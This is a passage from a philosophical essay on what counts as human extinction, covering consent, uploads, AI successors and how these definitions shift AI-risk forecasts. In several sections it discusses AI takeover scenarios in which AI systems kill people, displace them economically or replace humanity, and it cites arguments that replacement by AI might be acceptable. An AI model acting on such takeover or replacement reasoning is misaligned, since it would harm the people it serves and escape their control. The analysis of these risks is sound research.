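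A 60% vote can't make it voluntary for the other 40% to die, even though a majority can settle many other questions for everyone, such as how much tax to pay. If the majority end only their own lives, they don't obviously need anyone's permission. But if 99.9999% of 8 billion people chose to die, the 8,000 who refused would be scattered around the world, with no way to keep hospitals or power stations running. Estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last range from about 150 to 40,000, so the group might die out even if its members wanted to continue. Humanity's extinction would then be involuntary for the only people left to experience it, although almost everyone had chosen to stop.

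It seems too much to demand that billions of people go on living for centuries, or have children they don't want, for the sake of 8,000 dissenters. The majority could reasonably be expected to do less demanding things, such as helping the dissenters move to one place and teaching them the skills they would need. After an AI takeover, AI systems might be able to run the clinics and power stations for them. If the systems could easily do this and didn't, it would be misleading to say humanity had chosen to end.

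Children can't make an informed decision to stop. As long as people are having babies, someone is always too young to decide, so a unanimous ending would require everyone to stop having children and then wait until the youngest had grown up. Parents make many medical decisions for their children, but few people would let them choose death for a healthy child. If everyone lived out their lives instead, nobody would have to choose death, but the last children born would grow up in the world that Scheffler describes without having agreed to be the last.

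People who haven't been born can't consent to being created or to being left unborn, so if their lack of consent is an objection to one, it is an equally good objection to the other. The total view avoids this problem because it counts their wellbeing, whatever they would have agreed to.

An ending could also affect people who are already dead. Handfield models the wellbeing of one generation, *i*, in a history with *n* generations:

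*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

Here *p* stands for the goods a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for the goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects. A chosen ending can't change *p* for someone who died ten years earlier, but it can reduce *s*. If that person had spent her life founding a school, she would lose part of what she worked for, and nobody could ask her permission. The loss is probably smaller for people who died long ago. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy soon after his death, it would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. Anyone who doubts that later events can make a finished life go worse can ignore this part of the model.

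### A million separate decisions

Now suppose a million people don't age and have no children. Each year, 3% of them decide they have had enough and stop. All of them decide freely and understand what it means for them. About 48,000 people are left after 100 years, about 108 after 300 years, and only one after roughly 450.

The consent rule counts no deaths at any stage, but people's separate decisions to stop end humanity without anyone deciding that it should end. At the beginning, all million people might have hoped that they would stop one day and that humanity would carry on without them. In that case, they would all have voted against ending humanity if they had held a referendum.

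Each person consented to their own ending, many of them assuming that others would continue. If Scheffler is right, this assumption matters a great deal. A composer might understand what stopping means for her and stop contentedly after her last symphony because she expects orchestras to go on playing it. If she knew that others would stop too, and that the last orchestra would close within a century or two, she might stay, or try to persuade others to have children.

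Every departure also changes the choice for those who remain. The first people to stop could have stayed among friends in busy cities, but the last hundred must choose between stopping and living among empty buildings. The last hundred's consent may still be valid, as a patient's can be when all the options are bad, but it is poor evidence that they wanted humanity to end.

Publishing the population figures every year would help, but it would not turn separate decisions into a collective one. Someone who saw that only 50,000 people were left would also know that staying would make almost no difference to the total. Fishermen can likewise watch a stock collapse, each knowing that keeping one boat in port won't save it. To decide collectively, people would have to consider humanity's future together and have some way of acting on their answer, such as agreeing that a certain number would stay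 or raise children.

Greenblatt makes an exception for humans who make an informed decision to stop, but he doesn't specify whether he means a joint decision or many separate ones. Under his time limit, that ambiguity wouldn't affect this example, because about 108 people would still be alive after 300 years.

### Dwindling in an economy run by AI

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a gradual route to extinction, which he calls *industrial dehumanization*. Companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain one another without people. The economy then no longer depends on keeping humans fed and healthy, and humanity gives up control of the Earth to AI.

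Critch put the chance that everyone would be dead by 2050 at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points are for losing control of one of the first AI systems with human-level abilities, including cases where the loss of control leads to extinction through industrial dehumanization. The other 50 are for industrial dehumanization in cases where people avoid that first disaster. He expects 80% of those 50 points to arise between 2030 and 2040, and gives this as 44 points, although 80% of 50 is 40.

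Critch's 50% should be counted as a risk of involuntary death, even if every step towards it was a reasonable decision by some company or customer. Although the process is gradual, he expects people to die from pollution, a lack of resources, armed conflict or a combination of these, not from a choice to stop having children. Low birth rates alone could hardly cause extinction by his date of 2050, when a child born in 2030 would be only 20.

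One critic doubted that the gradual route would matter, because technology advanced enough to replace the whole human economy would probably kill everyone faster in some other way. Critch agreed about extinctions completed within a decade, but he was also considering slower ones.

A gentler version of his scenario is harder to classify. Suppose companies run by AI outbid people for land and electricity. Homes become smaller and more expensive, there is little paid work, and schools and maternity wards close as the number of children falls. Nobody starves, but couples have only one child on average, so the population halves every generation. With 30 years to a generation, eight billion people become about eight million after 300 years and die out after roughly 1,000. Dying out within 300 years would require an average of about one child for every five couples.

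Each couple's decision is reasonable, and nobody forces it on them. People already have fewer children because of the cost of housing, and we usually still consider that their own choice. But many of these couples might have wanted three children in an economy that still served human needs. In that case, family size was limited more by what they could manage than by how many children they wanted, and it is doubtful that humanity "could have continued" in the sense that Greenblatt's exception requires.

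It also matters whether people could still change the conditions together. Critch thinks humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction, and he wants to strengthen industries that care for people, such as healthcare. Suppose governments could still tax the AI companies to pay for homes and schools, but voters, after years of debate, decided to let the population dwindle. That would be close to a collective decision to stop. If governments had lost the power to tax the companies, the couples' choices would not be evidence of such a decision, and the outcome would be much closer to the extinctions that risk estimates are about.

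There may be no clear date on which governments lose that power. In the first century, voters could change course but might see no urgent reason to while billions of people were still alive. The 7,600 or so people left after 600 years would have an excellent reason to but might have no way to do it, and neither group would have decided that humanity should end.

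## Has humanity survived if only uploads or altered descendants remain?

If the 7,600 people left after six centuries of falling birth rates all uploaded before they died, every one of them might live on and keep their memories and friends. But no living member of *Homo sapiens* would remain once the last body had died.

The species can also survive the deaths of almost all its members. If AI systems killed all but 5,000 of eight billion people, about 99.99994% of humanity would be dead, but the survivors' descendants might fill the Earth again within a few thousand years. This would be nearly the worst possible outcome in an estimate of expected deaths, but it would not be included in an estimate of literal extinction.

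People who write about these risks use at least four definitions of humanity's survival. Humanity survives under all four if 5,000 people are left, but under just some of them if only uploads are left.

### No living *Homo sapiens*

The biological definition, which Sienicki and Sienicki use, is useful mainly because anyone can apply it without a theory of consciousness or personal identity. It also makes predictions of extinction harder to justify. People live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure, so a forecaster has to explain what would kill the survivors after global institutions had collapsed.

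This is also the ordinary meaning of the term. *Human extinction*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focused on extinction partly because people can agree fairly easily on what it is, but they noted that what counts as a human may become unclear. They mentioned a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, in which people replace themselves with digital emulations, and Robin Hanson's 2016 description of an economy where modified emulations do most of the work. They left open whether humanity should be considered extinct if the emulations carried on after the last biological human had died, because they suspected that the answer would make little difference to most safety research at the time, but thought it could become important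 later.

The answer would matter if an AI system transformed the Earth. Critch and Krueger point out that human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Many changes to the planet could therefore kill everyone with a body and leave uploads unharmed.

Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that human survival requires human bodies, so humanity would end if uploads or AI systems replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. She accepts that from the point of view of the cosmos, it wouldn't matter whether humans or machines did science and made music. But following Bernard Williams, she argues that it might matter to us, because we feel a kinship with our own kind.

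Her argument is stronger against AI systems than against uploads. If your sister uploaded, and the upload remembered your childhood and called you on your birthday, you would probably feel more kinship with her than with most living strangers.

Finneron-Burns also requires reason, culture and flourishing for humanity to survive, so on her view humanity could end while people were still alive. This would happen if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, if a surviving couple could have children but never rebuild the population, or if everyone lived a wretched life. The last case is hard to accept, because it implies that a cruel world government could make humanity extinct by making everybody miserable, and that a successful revolution would bring it back. It is more natural to say that humanity had survived in a terrible state.

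Uploads who never reproduce are a hard case for the biological definition. Imagine eight billion of them, who don't age and never create new minds. If accidents destroy one in 10,000 each year, the number left after *t* years is about:

8,000,000,000 × e^(−*t*/10,000)

The population would fall to one after about 228,000 years, which is not much shorter than the time *Homo sapiens* has existed so far. Under the biological definition, humanity would have been extinct throughout that time. Finneron-Burns discusses a contrasting case from Frick, in which each generation of humans starts from scratch and doesn't know that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. The uploads would have kept much of that.

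A population needs children to survive only because its members die. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which needs new trees to replace the old ones, and contrasts it with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which can last without being replaced. Uploads who don't age would be more like the Sphinx. Someone who thinks people are organisms can still deny that these uploads are human, but the uploads' lack of children adds little to that argument.

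### The human lineage

In March 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested using *human extinction* to mean that no members of the human lineage remain. He counted *Homo sapiens*, any species descended from it, posthumans and human uploads as part of that lineage. On this definition, humanity would have survived if eight billion uploads remained, even if they never had children.

The best argument for the lineage definition comes from ordinary evolution. If people kept having children for a million years, their descendants might eventually belong to a different species. Every child along the way would resemble its parents, and nobody would have to die early. Under the biological definition, humanity would have gone extinct at some point without anyone noticing. Bostrom, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, doubts that biologists' concept of a species identifies anything we should value.

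But our descendants might share none of our values. Suppose that after 10,000 years of editing their own minds, they feel no affection, make no art and are indifferent to suffering. They can trace their ancestry back to us through every generation, so they count as human under MacAskill's definition. Many people who hope humanity survives would be horrified by this future.

A defender of the definition could reply that humanity can survive in a bad state, just as we say a family has survived even if its only remaining member is a crook. This is a good reply, but it means that anyone who wants to know whether the future is worth having needs a second measure.

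The lineage's boundary is also unclear. It includes an emulation of a woman's brain, but presumably not a chatbot that has learned to imitate her from her diary. A model trained on her diary, her letters, a lifetime of video and some recordings of her brain activity would fall somewhere in between. MacAskill's definition doesn't specify how much of the person must carry over, or whether it must come from her brain rather than from what she wrote.

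### Any intelligent life from Earth

MacAskill also used the term *total extinction* for an outcome in which no intelligent life that originated on Earth remains. Humans could go extinct without total extinction if AI systems killed everyone and built their own civilisation, or if gorillas later evolved higher intelligence and built one.

He thought this was conceptually the cleanest definition, and it does avoid disputes about whether an upload is the person whose brain was scanned, or how much a descendant can change and still be human. It also separates two very different futures that are equally fatal for us, one in which an asteroid leaves no intelligent life on Earth and one in which a takeover leaves a civilisation behind.

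However, the definition is far from what people usually mean when they worry about extinction. If an AI system killed every human being and every upload, total extinction would not have happened, because the AI system is intelligent and comes from Earth. This would be true whether or not it had been trained on human writing. MacAskill himself warned that, in these terms, most work on AI safety is about improving futures in which "we survive". One participant in the discussion questioned whether an AI system is "life" at all.

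Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, identifies at least six types of extinction, two of which make a similar distinction in different words. *Terminal extinction* happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. *Final extinction* happens when it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, so an AI system that kills everyone would cause terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI would itself be the successor.

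### Successors who matter morally

Torres's third type is *normative extinction*, in which humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres imagines a world that looks exactly like ours, where people play music, do experiments and drink in bars but feel nothing. Many people think such a world would have no value. If they are right, replacing humanity with unconscious machines would be no better than leaving nothing behind.

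Greaves reaches a similar conclusion by revising a definition of existential catastrophe. She starts with the extinction of the human species, but argues that, from an impartial point of view, this need not be a catastrophe if another species or AI systems took our place, provided they had the properties that make humans special. She identifies these as intelligence and an especially high degree of sentience. She then considers "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but rejects "on Earth" because people who had moved to other planets would be no less valuable there. Her final definition refers to intelligent, sentient life originating on Earth, because a distant alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of everyone here.

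Greaves's approach is attractive mainly because it explains why survival is worth caring about. A civilisation without experience would pass the test for intelligent life but fail hers, as most people would want. Her view has an unexpected exception, though, since she writes that a takeover by AI without sentience need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then creates large numbers of other beings who live well.

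It would be hard to tell whether any of these conditions had been met. Participants in the 2025 discussion disagreed about whether AI systems that took over would be conscious. One argued that octopuses suggest consciousness is fairly easy to produce. They seem conscious although their last common ancestor with us was a simple worm, so either consciousness evolved more than once or a very basic nervous system is enough for it. Another participant expected developers to prefer systems without consciousness because they would be simpler and more useful. The octopus argument concerns brains made of neurons, so it would persuade only people who already think computers could be conscious.

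The table applies each definition to the hard cases. Greaves's exception would change whether the last row is an existential catastrophe.

| What remains | Biological | Lineage | Intelligent life | Intelligent and sentient life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people, after billions die | not extinct | not extinct | not extinct | not extinct |
| Uploads who never reproduce | extinct | not extinct | not extinct | not extinct if they are conscious |
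| A descendant species that shares none of our values | extinct | not extinct | not extinct | not extinct if its members are conscious |
| An AI system trained on human writing | extinct | extinct, unless it counts as a descendant | not extinct | not extinct if it is conscious |
| A machine civilisation that feels nothing | extinct | extinct, unless the machines count as descendants | not extinct | extinct |

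Greaves's approach has another consequence that many people will dislike. If intelligence and sentience are what matter, and AI systems have more of both, it might seem better for them to take our place. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives could use the planet's resources. Greaves makes the weaker claim that replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, which is compatible with thinking it would be a terrible crime against the people who died.

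Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, classes the wish to replace *Homo sapiens* with a superior successor as a form of pro-extinctionism. Torres points out that two people can both say they oppose human extinction even if one wants to preserve our species and the other wants to replace it. The label would be unfair to someone who is merely willing to count successors as human, such as a woman who hopes her great-grandchildren will be able to upload but doesn't hope for anyone to die out.

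### Whether AI systems could be our descendants

MacAskill includes uploads in the human lineage and treats a civilisation of AI systems as something else, but the economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that future AI systems with human-level abilities are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape their behaviour and that of their descendants. He thinks most human genes in this sense have been in culture instead of DNA for at least the last 10,000 years. In his view, we are now giving AI systems our laughter, friendship, art and law, and they will tend to pass these on to the systems they help to build.

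In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson takes his definition of descendants from the general theory of natural selection. Selection favours things that tend to cause similar things with the same tendency, and the later things are descendants of the earlier ones. He accepts the odd result that if you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are technically your descendants, as is a novel you write. Neither is very valuable as a descendant, because pebbles soon stop rolling and novels can't reproduce without people. The descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. Hanson expects advanced AI systems to do well by these standards.

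He thinks this should change how people feel about AI. Evolution favours being wary of rivals who live alongside us and indulgent towards descendants, even strange ones. He compares fear of AI with a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people who settle in space come to outnumber those who stay behind. Before anyone has left, the future settlers are some of our own descendants, not a rival group. He also does not think the present order would last if people refused to change. In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that it is likely to collapse without a radical change of course, and that a more adaptive successor would replace it.

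*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a reply to Hanson from a blog about cultural evolution, objects that he confuses different kinds of inheritance. Each person carries several lineages, and each lineage has its own generations. AI systems inherit our ideas but not our DNA. If all inheritance counted equally, the bacteria that leave our intestines would be our descendants too. On this view, people who resist AI successors are not making an evolutionary mistake, because their genetic lineage is competing with another lineage and could lose a lot.

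Even if Hanson is right about the word, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome AI successors. One of his readers pointed out that our instincts and traditions make us care about biological descendants, and that using the same word for AI systems doesn't make us care about them. The same point applies to Hanson's critics, because a lack of human DNA would be a poor reason not to care what happened to AI systems if they turned out to be kind and conscious.

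A stronger objection is that descent without shared values or consent is replacement. An AI system trained on human writing might learn to describe our values without sharing them. It could understand friendship well enough to write a moving novel about it, for example, and still have no interest in having friends. And if it killed everyone to make room for itself, nobody would have consented to being replaced.

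Neither condition can be strict, because ordinary descent often fails both. A villager from the year 1300 would be appalled by much of what her descendants believe, and nobody asked for her consent. We don't say that we replaced her. But she lived out her life, raised her children as she thought best, and had some influence on how they raised theirs. If someone had killed everyone in her village and moved into the houses, we would call that replacement, even if the killers had kept some of the villagers' culture.

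A takeover that killed everyone would also fail one of Hanson's own standards, because it would do as much harm as possible to our other descendants. He could reply that he doesn't expect AI systems to behave like that, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the real disagreement is over whether they will. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's critique. People fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments or produce a future with almost no value. Hanson thinks these beliefs are false, so the extra fear must be a prejudice in favour of our own group. But if the beliefs are true, the fear is reasonable, whatever we call the AI systems.

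Whether we call AI systems descendants therefore affects whether we say humanity survived much more than it affects what we should do. "Descendants" would be a fair description if people understood what they were doing, freely handed the future to AI systems that shared their values and then lived out their lives. Most of the takeovers that risk estimates cover would not meet these conditions.

### When people can't agree that extinction has happened

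MacAskill suggested his two terms during an online debate about whether it is more important to prevent extinction or to improve futures in which we survive. The organisers had defined extinction as the end of intelligent life originating on Earth, and participants soon asked what this covered. The organisers added a note to *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, explaining that it would not count as extinction if AI systems killed all the humans but were conscious and lived good lives long afterwards, because the AI systems would secure the value of the future.

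In *Discussion Thread* (2025), Toby Tremlett considered making explicit the rule that it would not be extinction if humans died out and morally valuable digital minds remained. It would be extinction if the remaining AI systems were intelligent but had no consciousness or moral value. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to "baking judgements about what's morally valuable into the question". He thought it might work for moral realists, who believe there are objective facts about value. People who don't believe in such facts might keep disagreeing about whether extinction had happened.

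Suppose humanity is gone and a billion conscious AI systems spend every moment mildly content, but have no friendships or curiosity and never do anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would say there had been no extinction, while someone who thinks a good life needs love or achievement might say there had. The two could agree about every physical fact and everything the AI systems experience, and further observation would not resolve their disagreement.

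The objection applies to moral realists too. They think there is a correct answer about what has value, but they disagree about what it is as much as anyone. Two realists might therefore never agree on whether humanity was extinct.

Cotton-Barratt also asked about an AI civilisation with no moral value except for a small amount in one part of the system. If any amount of value is enough for an outcome not to count as extinction, humanity could count as having survived because of a single contented subroutine. Someone would have to choose a threshold for any stricter definition.

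These problems are more serious for a definition of extinction than for Greaves's purpose. She wants to define existential catastrophe, which is about lost value, so moral judgments belong in her definition. As with chosen endings, it is better to keep moral judgments out of the definition of extinction, so that people can agree that *Homo sapiens* has died out and uploads remain, even if they disagree about how bad that is.

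So far, definitions don't seem to be the main reason people disagree about existential risk from AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about this risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

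However, speakers left 39.7% of the definitions in their arguments unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual claims. Two guests could agree that extinction is unacceptable, and unless someone asked them about a world of uploads, they would not discover that only one of them counts it as extinction.

Cotton-Barratt proposed avoiding the word "extinction" and using four aims that MacAskill had listed: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has a future, making human control of the future more likely, improving futures that humans control, and improving futures that AI systems control. The debate would then have been between the first two aims and the last two. This makes it clear where preventing an AI takeover belongs, but the list still relies on the word "human". If uploads governed the world, people would have to decide whether humans were in control before they could say which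 aim had succeeded.

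## How far do these definitions move the risk numbers?

The choice of definition can change a forecast of extinction more than fourfold if many of the futures the forecaster has in mind end with everybody uploaded. It hardly changes the forecast if nearly all the risk comes from AI systems killing everyone, since most people would call that extinction.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt's figures for Redwood Research assume that an AI takeover has happened, and the largest risk is that industrial expansion then kills people as a side effect. He gives a roughly 70% chance that AI systems would be slightly motivated to keep people alive and that this would be enough. He also allows for a 30% chance that they would care much more than that, and for the possibility that they wouldn't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of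 people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

AI systems that actively want people dead add a 4% chance of extinction. The takeover itself adds 5% in cases where industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone, because AI systems might kill people in order to win or to stay in power. These risks add up to about 24%, and Greenblatt gives the total as roughly 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore:

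0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that a takeover would kill half the population.

Greenblatt does not estimate how many of the survivors would be uploads, so nobody can convert his 51% into a figure for the biological rule. The figure would stay at 51% if none of the survivors were uploads, rise to about 76% if half were, and reach 100% if all were. His 25% for extinction could also rise as high as 100% under the biological rule, depending on how often only uploads remain.

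Disagreements about what AI systems would do can change the numbers just as much. Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems would care about people even a little at 85%, but one commenter on his notes put it at no more than 10–15%. If we use 12.5% and keep Greenblatt's 80% chance that a slight motivation is enough, the 70% falls to 10%.

### One set of forecasts, four extinction figures

An invented example shows how the definitions change the risk numbers when the forecasts stay the same. Suppose a takeover is 20% likely, close to Christiano's 22%, and 25% of takeovers lead to extinction, as Greenblatt estimates. In a fifth of those extinctions, everyone persists as a faithful, conscious upload but rejects being one. In 30% of the takeovers without extinction, all the survivors are uploads who gave informed consent. In 10% of worlds without a takeover, everyone eventually uploads by choice.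 Of the figures used in this example, only the 25% comes from a published forecast.

| Outcome | Probability | Consent rule | Continuity rule | Biological rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone | 4% | extinct | extinct | extinct |
| Takeover, and only unwilling uploads remain | 1% | extinct | not extinct | extinct |
| Takeover, and only willing uploads remain | 4.5% | not extinct | not extinct | extinct |
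| No takeover, and everyone uploads by choice | 8% | not extinct | not extinct | extinct |
| **Probability of extinction** | | **5%** | **4%** | **17.5%** |

The calculations are:

Consent rule: 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

Continuity rule: 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 4%

Biological rule, takeovers only: 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 9.5%

Biological rule, all worlds: 9.5% + (0.80 × 0.10) = 17.5%

A forecaster could report a risk of 4%, 5%, 9.5% or 17.5% from the same set of predictions, depending on the definition of survival. The consent and continuity rules differ by only one percentage point because forced uploading of everyone is rare in this example. The biological figure is much higher, and nearly half of it comes from worlds where no AI system ever takes over.

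The choice of definition changes expected deaths less than it changes the chance of extinction. After a takeover, expected deaths are Greenblatt's 51% under the consent rule, 46% under the continuity rule and 66% under the biological rule. The highest figure is about 1.4 times the lowest, while the corresponding extinction figures, 9.5% and 4%, differ by a factor of 2.4. Extinction depends only on whether anyone is left, so a few survivors can change the result. If only 1,000 people, instead of everyone, persisted as unwilling uploads in those worlds, the continuity rule would still give a 4% chance of extinction, but expected deaths would rise to almost 51%.

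The definition also matters more to people who think a takeover is unlikely:

| Probability of takeover | Extinction, consent rule | Extinction, biological rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 10.8% | about 21 |
| 20% | 5% | 17.5% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 2 |

Someone who gives takeover a 2% chance expects most futures to go well. In this example, one in ten of those good futures ends with everyone choosing to upload. The biological rule counts that as extinction, so uploading makes up about nine-tenths of this person's extinction risk. This optimist would report an 11% chance of extinction and could sound more worried than someone who sees a 5% chance that AI systems kill everyone.

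### What a cause or a deadline removes

In the example, Greenblatt's requirement that the takeover cause the extinction excludes the 8% in which people upload without a takeover, which lowers the biological figure from 17.5% to 9.5%. A looser requirement that AI be the cause might not exclude that 8%. If AI systems invented the scanners and ran the clinics, forecasters could disagree about whether AI or people caused the extinction.

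Deadlines matter because killing can be quick, while persuading everyone to upload would probably take generations. Suppose all the outcomes in the example happen within 300 years from now. The killings and the forced uploading all happen within 50 years, but only a third of the cases of willing uploading after a takeover do, and only an eighth of the cases without one. The biological rule then gives:

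| Deadline | Any cause | Only extinctions that a takeover causes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 17.5% | 9.5% |
| 50 years | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The consent and continuity figures stay at 5% and 4% with either deadline. With a 50-year deadline and a requirement that a takeover be the cause, the three rules give between 4% and 6.5%, a difference that would be small compared with the other uncertainties in a forecast. The definition should matter even less for the first five years after human-level AI, since Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that uploading would have happened by then.

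Greenblatt's 300-year limit starts at the takeover, so it can't apply to a world without one. Comparing worlds with and without a takeover requires a calendar date instead.

### From under 1% to about 90%

The same problem arose among real forecasters in the March 2025 online debate for which MacAskill suggested his terms. The organisers' footnote defined "our" and "we" in the debate question as intelligent life originating on Earth. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, invited philosophers and other forum users to discuss the question in writing. A participant called finm asked how likely the others thought this kind of extinction was this century.

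| Participant | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| finm | much less than 1% | no intelligent life from Earth remains, including AI systems |
| Will MacAskill | 1–5% | a "point of no return" this century, after which intelligent life never recovers |
| Greg Colbourn | about 90% | misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere, unless a well-enforced global moratorium prevents it |

The answers differ at least ninetyfold, but they describe different events. finm's figure was low partly because finm didn't count an outcome as extinction if AI systems survived, and struggled to imagine an AI disaster that left no AI behind. Colbourn, who founded the organisation CEEALAR and campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that AI successors probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally. Under finm's definition, a superintelligence that destroyed the biosphere and survived would not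 have caused extinction, so Colbourn's figure might fall close to zero even if his predictions stayed the same.

MacAskill's answer also differed in timing. finm asked about extinction happening this century, whereas MacAskill estimated the chance that it would become inevitable this century. He imagined an event this century that killed *Homo sapiens* and most other mammals, after which no species capable of advanced technology ever evolved again. The last life on Earth might not die for another billion years or so.

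The participants also disagreed about facts. Colbourn expected a superintelligence to wipe out the biosphere unless governments stopped its development, a prediction many AI researchers doubt. David Manheim thought the most likely outcome was that AI without sentience would replace us, because we have little control over AI systems and don't know how to create sentience.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance that AI systems will kill everyone this century and then run a civilisation of their own. One thinks there is a 90% chance that these AI systems would be conscious, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. If extinction means that no humans remain, both should answer 30%. If it means that no humans or AI systems remain, both should answer 0%. If it means that no humans or conscious AI systems remain, the first should answer 3% and the second 27%. The drop from 30% to 0% comes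 entirely from the definition. The gap between 3% and 27% comes from the forecasters' disagreement about consciousness, which affects their answers only under the last definition.

The footnote also changed which danger people thought was most important. Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way intelligent life from Earth could end, because it could kill every human before another intelligent species evolved, and he doubted one ever would. In the *Discussion Thread*, Owen Cotton-Barratt thought future war was the main risk of literal extinction. He put nearly all AI risk, even outcomes in which every human died, on the other side of the debate, which was about improving futures in which "we" survive.

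This was a correct reading of the footnote, but it confused people. One user, Robi Rahman, thought Cotton-Barratt had voted at the wrong end of the scale. William Kiely objected that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the question and said he had ignored it when he voted. Two people who voted at the same point on the scale could therefore have been answering different questions. Colbourn proposed a short survey of voters' background assumptions, since their votes were hard to interpret without knowing their estimates of extinction risk and of the chance that AI successors would matter morally.

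### A wider outcome and a longer period

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 to find out why they disagreed about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, with the typical sceptic spending 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The median forecasts at the end were:

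| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| major population decline, very low self-reported wellbeing or extinction from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median was about 167 times the sceptics' for catastrophe by 2100, but 1.3 times for the wider set of harms over 1,000 years. Because both the outcome and the period changed, we can't tell how much of the difference came from each, or conclude that the narrow definition had hidden broad agreement between the groups. To find out, the organisers would need to compare forecasts of the narrow outcome over 1,000 years and of the wider set of harms by 2100.

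Other answers suggest that timing mattered a lot. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects humans to stay in charge for another four centuries can think AI is very dangerous in the long run and still estimate a tiny risk by 2100.

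The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the risk of the same outcome by 2100, so its definition is unlikely to explain much of the gap between their medians of 0.12% and 20%. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing every human would remain difficult for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Discussion did little to narrow the gap. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found for testing their disagreement by 2030 would be expected to close the gap by only about 5%.

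The definition still affects how outsiders can use the 20% figure, which covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Rosenberg welcomed Greenblatt's suggestions on how to define a takeover and hoped to use details like these in future questions.

A reader who combined the two sets of estimates could be wrong by a factor of four if they confused takeover with catastrophe. If they took the concerned group's 20% as the chance of a takeover and multiplied it by Greenblatt's 25%, they would get a 5% chance of extinction. But if the 20% were entirely extinction after a takeover, Greenblatt's figure would imply an 80% chance of takeover. The implied chance is probably below 80%, because some of the 20% was for collapse.

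### When the extra years might not be yours

Definitions can also change how much risk seems reasonable to accept. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when people alive today would benefit from launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because people will die of old age and disease if nobody builds it.

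In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that AI kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97%

The 97% is the risk at which expected years of life break even, not a risk that Bostrom recommends taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

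Bostrom's 1,400 years are in a living body, and he leaves uploading out of the calculation. But suppose medicine could not extend life that far, and the only way to get the other 1,360 years was to upload after 40 ordinary years. If there is a probability *s* that the upload would be you, the condition becomes:

(1 − *x*) × (40 + 1,360*s*) > 40

With a 30% chance that the upload would be you, the break-even risk is 91%, and with a 10% chance it is 77%. If the upload certainly wouldn't be you, the break-even risk is zero, because you would gain nothing. The effect is stronger when the gain is small. If uploading added only 20 years, a 30% chance that the upload would be you would lower the break-even risk from 33% to 13%.

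Someone who never uploads could have a similar doubt, since few of their present memories and values might last 1,400 years. Suppose each future year matters to you in proportion to how many of the direct links to your present self remain. If the annual risk of death is *m* and the links lapse at a rate *d*, a life is worth 1/(*m* + *d*) of today's years. The break-even risk is then:

1 − (1/1,400 + *d*) / (1/40 + *d*)

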